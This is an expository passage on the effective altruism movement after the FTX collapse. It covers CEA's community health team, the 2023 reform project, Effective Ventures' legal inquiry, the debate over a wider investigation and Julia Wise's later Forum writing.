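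The team asked people planning work in areas it might know about to "loop us in, but don't assume it's totally covered or uncovered". This warning was sensible after FTX, because members could easily have assumed that a team with such broad responsibilities was watching the movement's largest donors.

Some readers thought the problem was the team's remit. One compared the team to a risk management group that had just lived through several catastrophes and responded by adding miscellaneous projects to its name. A team member replied that nearly everything on the team's list was there because it could be a source of the biggest risks. Wise thought it "very plausible" that EA needed more capacity for managing risk and said the reform project might look into it. The team had also built a tool for mapping overlaps among the boards, staff and advisers of EA organisations, which was closer to what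 the critic wanted.

The team was considering two larger changes. It might leave CEA, EV or both, which would make it more independent but could make coordination harder. It might also do more work in AI safety, such as looking into concerns about individuals and supporting people's well-being. One reader objected that this would tie the reputations of EA and AI safety more closely together. Another noted that the team could ban someone from CEA's conferences but would have much less power over people outside EA. The team conceded this but expected some people in AI safety to welcome advice.

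A third reader raised the team's links with funders. Some team members advised EA Funds, a grantmaker that was also part of EV. The reader asked whether grantmakers would hear about it if a socially awkward person unknowingly made someone uncomfortable at an event and later applied for a grant. The reader thought team members should give up the advisory role.

### A complaint about a board member

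A separate matter damaged trust in the team that spring. On 20 February 2023 EV's British board published a statement on the resignation of one of its members. The team had received reports of sexual misconduct by him. EV's two charities commissioned an external investigation into the reports and the team's response to them.

The team ran its own review at the same time. Wise and Ross each wrote a retrospective, and Low reread the reports to assess separately how the team could have handled them. People outside the team read anonymised versions of past cases. Messinger, who oversaw the review, consulted human resources professionals, ombudspeople and an employment lawyer. She did not report to Ross during the review, partly to limit the conflict of interest. These were reasonable precautions, but Messinger and Low were still reviewing close colleagues. The external investigation was more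 independent of the team, although the organisation that commissioned it had an interest in the result.

EV's American board published a summary of the investigation on 29 January 2024. The EA Forum's *CEA Community Health and Special Projects Team*, an index of posts by and about the team, lists the summary with 90 karma and 124 comments. The summary drew more than twice as many comments as Wise's offer of support in November 2022 but far less karma, so it probably provoked much more argument.

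The two surveys asked about CEA as a whole, so it is difficult to measure how much the case reduced trust in the team. In the follow-up, 3% of those who explained their dissatisfaction cited scandals involving harassment as very important. That figure does not show how people with sensitive complaints would have viewed the case, and the team depended on such people coming forward.

Other members wrote about their own dealings with the team. Daystar Eld published *My life would be much harder without the Community Health Team. I think yours might too* in September 2023, four months before the investigation summary, and it received 257 karma. Frances Lorenz's *My experience with the Community Health team at CEA* received 174 karma in December 2024. These accounts are good evidence that the team could help particular people, but weak evidence of how often it did, because people with bad experiences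 would have had to describe a private problem in public. The person who made the withdrawn complaint had found that too difficult.

### The movement's reputation in 2026

FTX had affected outsiders much less than members, mainly because few outsiders had heard of EA. The mid-2023 summary describes an American survey in which 233 people had encountered EA. When asked what EA meant or where they had come across it, 18 of them mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. A reader pointed out that this was 7.7% of the people who knew about EA, and that the questions would miss anyone who thought less of EA because of FTX but did not mention it.

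CEA believed the worst was over by early 2026. Its chief executive, Zach Robinson, and his chief of staff wrote in *Building Sustainable Momentum* (2026) that public perception seemed to have "at least stabilized". They relied on research by Rethink Priorities from February to April 2025, which found mostly positive feelings among people familiar with EA, much as in the previous year. They did not claim much credit for this. Participation in CEA's programmes had grown by 20 to 25% in 2025 after two years of decline, and they thought morale was much better. CEA has an interest in announcing a recovery, but it also admitted that it had only three of the seven communications staff it had wanted by the end of 2025, partly because damage to EA's image made some candidates nervous.

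The next test was *The Altruists*, an eight-part Netflix drama about FTX. *SiobhanBall's Quick takes* had warned that the title and premise alone would probably revive the association between EA, crypto and the collapse. Tess Newton Palmer, who leads marketing and communications at CEA, wrote on the Forum that to prepare, CEA was updating its introductory website for the newcomers it expected in November, looking for more spokespeople and offering stories to journalists, though only a few of those stories had led to coverage. This approach was much less cautious than in earlier years and close to what Arepo had asked for in December 2022.

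Newton Palmer wrote that critical posts spread further than favourable ones, and that on a bad day one critical thread had outperformed everything positive published that day. CEA regularly corrected factual errors, but this rarely changed the larger story people told about EA. She thought CEA was partly at fault because it had been better at writing for people who already agreed with it. A relative newcomer, replying to *About The Altruists, the Netflix series on FTX*, complained that many people still thought first of Bankman-Fried when they heard the movement's name.

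The Netflix series *The Altruists* came out on 19 November 2026, and Amazon planned to release a documentary, *The Boy Who Stole Billions?*, on 30 November. According to The Ringer's *The Philosophy of SBF* (2026), both try to explain FTX through its deep roots in effective altruism. Berman (2026), in *'The Altruists' Review*, thought the Netflix series implausible because it blames the company's fall on a toxic romance.

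## The reform project and the dispute over an investigation

### From a first sketch to a "task force"

Wise first sketched a project on reforms in December 2022, the month after FTX failed. She spent the next few months asking for advice and finding out whether others wanted to take part. On 27 April 2023 she announced it with Ozzie Gooen, president of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. In *Seeking expertise to improve EA organizations*, Wise and Gooen (2023) wrote that a "task force" would sort through reform ideas and recommend the most promising to EA organisations. They were looking for people who knew about whistleblowing, non-profit boards, conflicts of interest or running large communities. They also said the project would not be a retrospective on FTX.

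By June, Sam Donald, a strategy fellow at Open Philanthropy, had joined them, and about a dozen other people were commenting on drafts and ideas. According to *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* (2023), the three planned to write 5- to 15-page reports for particular organisations, most likely Open Philanthropy and EV, with recommendations that the organisations could refuse. CEA was part of EV, so Donald and Wise would both have been advising their own employers.

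A reader named Lilly objected that the project's mandate was very broad and overlapped with that of the community health team, which also had Wise as a central member. External investigators were then examining how that team had handled complaints about an EV board member. Lilly doubted that a group including Wise would properly consider a drastic reform such as abolishing the team. Wise agreed that her project was the wrong one to evaluate her own colleagues and said that separate investigations were doing so. She had wanted people from several organisations to spend more time on these questions than they otherwise would, without the work belonging to any one team.

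Gooen replied that nobody senior in the movement had ordered or supervised the project and that he was volunteering about five hours a week, which made the name "task force" harder to defend. Another reader complained that projects connected to CEA repeatedly seemed to claim an area, after which everyone else stayed away and nothing happened. Gooen apologised if the group had given that impression, though he was unsure whether anyone had held back. The group dropped "task force" from its name that month.

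In November 2023, Wise, Gooen and Donald wrote in *Project on organizational reforms in EA* that the project's "overly-grand name" was a mistake that might have made the work look more official or comprehensive than it was. They estimated the total work at about two person-months, most of it by Wise.

### What the project produced

The three published their results on 9 November 2023 in six posts, grouped on the Forum as *2023 project on reforms in EA*. Wise had interviewed about 20 people (about 25 in the June update) in six countries, including current and former leaders of EA organisations, board members and whistleblowing specialists. She had also read and catalogued nearly every Forum post and comment on reform from the past year, while Donald compiled a separate list for Open Philanthropy.

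They found few clear wins. Thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a proposal would do good or harm, and some changes with clearer benefits, such as attracting a wider range of donors, were hard to make. Wise later recalled that she and Gooen had disagreed mainly about centralisation, with Gooen often proposing more and Wise leaning towards less. She guessed that this was because he had worked at small organisations and she had worked at a larger one.

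The results were also more modest than the June plan. The team sent advice about board membership to two large organisations, both of which were already reviewing their boards, and wrote general guides for everyone else. In *Further possible projects on EA reform*, Wise and Gooen (2023) wrote that much of the advice they had collected on boards was for small, narrow ones to add members and a broader range of skills. Wise did not expect this to offer much new to an organisation in an unusual position.

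The guide to conflicts of interest was for grantmakers. Organisations commonly had rules for hiring and managing friends or partners, but fewer had rules for giving them grants. Wise and Gooen warned that a weak policy might encourage people to disclose a conflict without changing any decision.

Another guide covered whistleblowing and other ways to raise a concern. A lawyer had told the project that a confidentiality agreement could explicitly allow staff to report problems to a particular body. Funders could also announce that they would strongly disapprove of retaliation, but it would still be hard to stop an employer from giving a bad reference. When a Forum member later claimed that no major EA organisation had a whistleblowing system, Wise replied that this was untrue, though she accepted that neither the law nor internal policies covered every case. A reader suspected that these gaps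 were more painful in EA than in most industries, which seems likely because a few funders support so many of EA's employers.

The most popular of the six posts, with 134 karma, collected advice from about eight people who had worked at, or sat on the boards of, organisations whose leadership went seriously wrong. Some organisations were part of the movement and others were only loosely connected to it. Several of the stories were about leaders who controlled information. At one organisation, the leader decided who talked to whom, and key staff took a long time to realise that colleagues shared their grievances. At another, the board approved important decisions that the leader had already settled in informal conversations. One organisation had a whistleblowing policy, but it was hard to use against the leader, who controlled the process.

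The interviewees advised boards to survey staff anonymously, with the answers going straight to the board, and to get to know a range of senior employees instead of relying on the chief executive's account. They said a board that suspected trouble should give one member responsibility for it, start keeping written records and get legal advice early. They advised staff to compare notes with colleagues, write down exactly what they thought had happened, and talk to friends outside the movement. One person who had told the board they would quit unless the leader left was glad they had, and wished they had decided to sooner.

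Interviewees disagreed about conflicts of interest. One recommended great caution, while another thought that boards should worry less about them and more about whether their members were competent. Wise also included an account of a board that had kept a leader whom an employee had accused of being dangerous. The person who gave the account thought the board was right. Another interviewee described an organisation full of young people who were scared to leave because they had little in savings and depended on it for both income and friendships. Some of FTX's grantees had been in a similar position, although they had not worked for Bankman-Fried.

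Most of these lessons are about a bad employer, but Bankman-Fried was mainly a donor to EA organisations. A better board would not have given a charity access to FTX's accounts. Wise and Gooen did list projects closer to the problem, such as a permanent team to vet donors and investigate misconduct. In a rough grid, Wise rated this team as potentially very beneficial but hard to set up. She put advice on board membership, which the project had given, among the smaller benefits.

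They also listed an alternative to the community health team, arguing that people should not expect a team to police its own bosses or main funders. In doing so, they conceded much of Lilly's objection, though they left the work to someone else.

### Effective Ventures' own inquiry

Effective Ventures had meanwhile hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Zach Robinson became chief executive of EV's American charity in January 2023 and later also of CEA. Robinson (2024) wrote in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that the investigators conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. They found no evidence that anyone at EV, including its trustees and the heads of its projects, had known about the fraud.

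EV had wanted to prepare for possible legal action by the FTX estate, show the British charity regulator that it was dealing with the problem, and learn whether anyone should lose an influential position. The legal fees for the investigation and related work exceeded $750,000. Robinson said EV would not publish further details, because some people had spoken in confidence and publication could waive legal privilege, which protects communications with lawyers from disclosure.

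The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, held its own inquiry into EV's British charity and found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over the FTX Foundation's money. These findings largely resolve the suspicion that EV's leaders took part in a crime, but they do not establish whether any leader promoted Bankman-Fried despite having good reason to distrust him, which many critics wanted to know.

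EV made larger changes than any the reform project had recommended. It appointed chief executives, replaced every member of both boards, and decided to turn its projects into independent organisations and then close. It also began background checks on anyone giving more than $50,000. CEA's 2021 policy had set a lower threshold, but Robinson could not tell how much effort had gone into researching donors before FTX failed. He thought exposing the fraud would have taken at least an expert audit.

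Robinson also explained the silence that had frustrated readers in November 2022. For the rest of that year, EV's staff and board members needed central approval for any public statement about FTX. In February 2023 EV narrowed the rule to comments on its own relationship with FTX and its legal structure. MacAskill, then a trustee, tried many times to publish something, but EV's lawyers strongly advised the charities not to let him. The policy also covered CEA's staff, so Wise may well have needed approval for her post saying that leaders could not say much.

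When EV pressed its outside lawyers for their reasoning, it often found that their advice was too broad, but the few people who could have changed the policy had little time to do so. Robinson believed the restrictions had seriously damaged members' understanding of events and contributed to their loss of trust. But he was unsure whether adopting the restrictions had been a mistake, because they might have prevented lawsuits. His account supports Milan Griffes's complaint in 2022 that leaders were choosing to stay quiet, except that EV made the choice for some who wanted to speak.

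### Calls for a wider investigation

In their November 2023 summary, Wise and colleagues included a comprehensive investigation into the links between FTX and EA among the projects they would like to see. As far as they knew, nobody was doing one. In April 2024, Rob Bensinger, a Forum member, wrote in *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* that Wise and Gooen had apparently called for an investigation five months earlier. Wise told him that she had "listed it as a possible project rather than calling for it exactly", and he published the correction. A commenter disputed the correction, pointing out that the item was listed under the heading "Projects and programs we'd like to see".

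The commenter was right about the summary, which also described the projects under that heading as promising. But Wise had not treated the idea as urgent. Her grid listed an FTX investigation as medium benefit and hard to carry out. The longer list included a warning that people who had behaved badly would not want to talk and that everyone's lawyers would have told them not to.

Rebecca Kagan was much more forceful. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, Kagan (2024) attributed her 2023 resignation from EV's American board to significant disagreements with the board and EA's leaders over their actions before and after the collapse. She wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and afterwards shown no interest in reforms or investigations. She wanted an external inquiry with public results, and thought CEA was a logical place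 to organise it. Kagan had seen EV's decisions from the inside, so her criticism deserves more weight than most, though her short post did not name the leaders or describe the warnings.

In July 2024 a pseudonymous member published *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2024), which listed facts that leaders had seldom or never volunteered. Bankman-Fried had served on CEA's board, reportedly from 2016 to 2019, and had worked at CEA for about two months before founding Alameda. By the end of 2016 he had supplied about a tenth or more of all the money 80,000 Hours had ever raised.

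The author also cited a New Yorker report that in July 2022 someone had warned a private online group of EA leaders that Bankman-Fried was under criminal investigation. MacAskill said he did not recall seeing the warning. Two years later, according to the author, no leader had publicly acknowledged it except to deny having seen it.

One reply to the pseudonymous post asked why effective altruism should be responsible for failing to detect a fraud that the market had also missed. The author had already written that it was very unlikely that any leader knew about the fraud or should have foreseen it. The dispute was over how leaders had handled the warnings they received.

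Several people offered reasons why no such inquiry had taken place. Someone involved in the movement's early response told Bensinger that the main obstacles were practical. Leaders were exhausted, lawyers were advising silence, old confidentiality agreements covered some of the relevant meetings, and a court might force investigators to hand over what witnesses had told them. Many leaders also believed they already knew what had happened and found it rather dull. Gooen suggested another explanation, though he said it was likely to be wrong. He said an inquiry would have required the few people at the top to investigate one another, and they did not much need the community's trust because they controlled the funding.

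A commenter on Kagan's post argued that an inquiry would teach the movement little about preventing fraud. The commenter wrote that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud and that no bank would rely on its executives happening to hear them. The commenter thought it would be better to study the controls that public companies use. Oliver Habryka replied that this was exactly why he wanted an investigation. He thought EA's leaders still planned to rely on rumours, and that a detailed account of the failure might persuade them to stop. Another reader objected to the word "rumour" because people who had worked with Bankman-Fried had reported serious dishonesty they had seen themselves.

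In October 2024, Robinson made the most careful case against an inquiry. He argued that an investigator would need private information to learn anything new, and that the people who had it had legal and reputational reasons to withhold it. They would probably cooperate only if the findings were anonymous and contained little detail, and he thought such findings would not rebuild trust. He also argued that members would not believe an investigator from an established EA organisation, and doubted that an outsider would understand the movement well enough to convince them.

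This is a serious problem for an inquiry into private conversations, but a much smaller one for a chronology. CEA could publish the dates of Bankman-Fried's time on its board, his job and his donations without relying on reluctant witnesses. It could also ask the members of the leaders' group what they did about the July 2022 warning, and report how many declined to answer.

In April, CEA staff, Habryka and Kagan all confirmed to Bensinger that nobody had carried out a wider investigation and none was planned. In October, Robinson said that EV planned no further inquiry and that he was not convinced EV or CEA should pay for a public one. By then, some of those involved, including MacAskill, had published their own accounts, but readers still had to piece these together themselves.

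### Wise's later writing

Wise joined the argument about silence on 13 November 2024, about two weeks after Robinson's post. In *Julia_Wise's Quick takes*, a thread of short notes, she wrote that some people readily publish what they have heard about an organisation, while many organisations rarely reply. She often heard better-informed people say in private that a public claim was false. Correcting it publicly would take time from their other work, and might need approval from their communications staff and lead to a long discussion.

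She asked readers to remember this when an outsider accused an organisation of something "shady-sounding". The accusation might be true, true but harmless in context, or wrong. If it was wrong, the organisation might not want to spend time on a reply, or might be about to post one that few people would notice. Most readers would be unable to tell these cases apart. To defend slower communication, she gave the example of a board member who had rushed to defend an organisation and got a fact wrong, which the organisation then had to correct.

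Will Aldred, another Forum member, thought a mostly accurate comment with one mistake was far better than no comment. He argued that EA organisations were supposed to be on the same side as their readers, so when deciding whether to spend half a day explaining themselves, they should count the time it would save everyone else. He also disliked rules requiring staff to have their comments checked. Wise's advice to readers was sensible, but Aldred had the better argument about what organisations should do. If readers cannot tell an unfair accusation from a fair one, only the organisation can help them, and EV had just shown how much trust an organisation could lose by staying silent.

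Her next post bearing on the crisis, *Positive effects of EA on mental health* (Wise, Low and Darnell, 2025), responded to the theory that the movement is unusually bad for its members' mental health. Most respondents to the 2022 EA Survey had said that their involvement had a neutral or positive effect on it. Newer members, younger people and students reported slightly greater improvement, and the effect did not differ significantly by gender, race or level of engagement. Wise and her co-authors acknowledged that people who leave after bad experiences are probably under-represented, and that stress over FTX might have changed the results since then. Some respondents to the December 2022 survey had reported that the crisis harmed their mental health.

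One commenter expected the true effect to be roughly neutral, and Wise agreed that this was a good starting assumption. Low pointed to some evidence against the idea that many unhappy people leave after a few years. If they did, the long-standing members who remained should report better effects than newcomers, but the survey leaned slightly the other way. Lorenzo Buonanno cautioned that people tend to overrate the benefits of whatever they have chosen to do. He guessed that most smokers think smoking is neutral or good for their mental health. Low accepted that the true effect could be worse than the survey suggested, though she had expected more negative answers because so many people in difficulty came to her.

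Another reader wanted a survey of people who had left the movement. Low replied that Rethink Priorities had received funding for work that might help with this.

None of the 20 posts on Wise's Forum profile from November 2023 to April 2026 has FTX in its title. The post with the most karma (363) was *Still donating half*, from December 2024. A year later she wrote *In a discouraging world, you can afford to change things* (Wise, 2025) for people new to the idea of effective giving or a pledge. She wrote that money cannot do much about many of the world's appalling problems but can help with some. She recommended setting aside part of one's income as a regular budget item instead of giving on impulse. She also suggested a separate budget for causes that improve life in one's own community, which she considered perfectly valid but did not count as money for changing the world.
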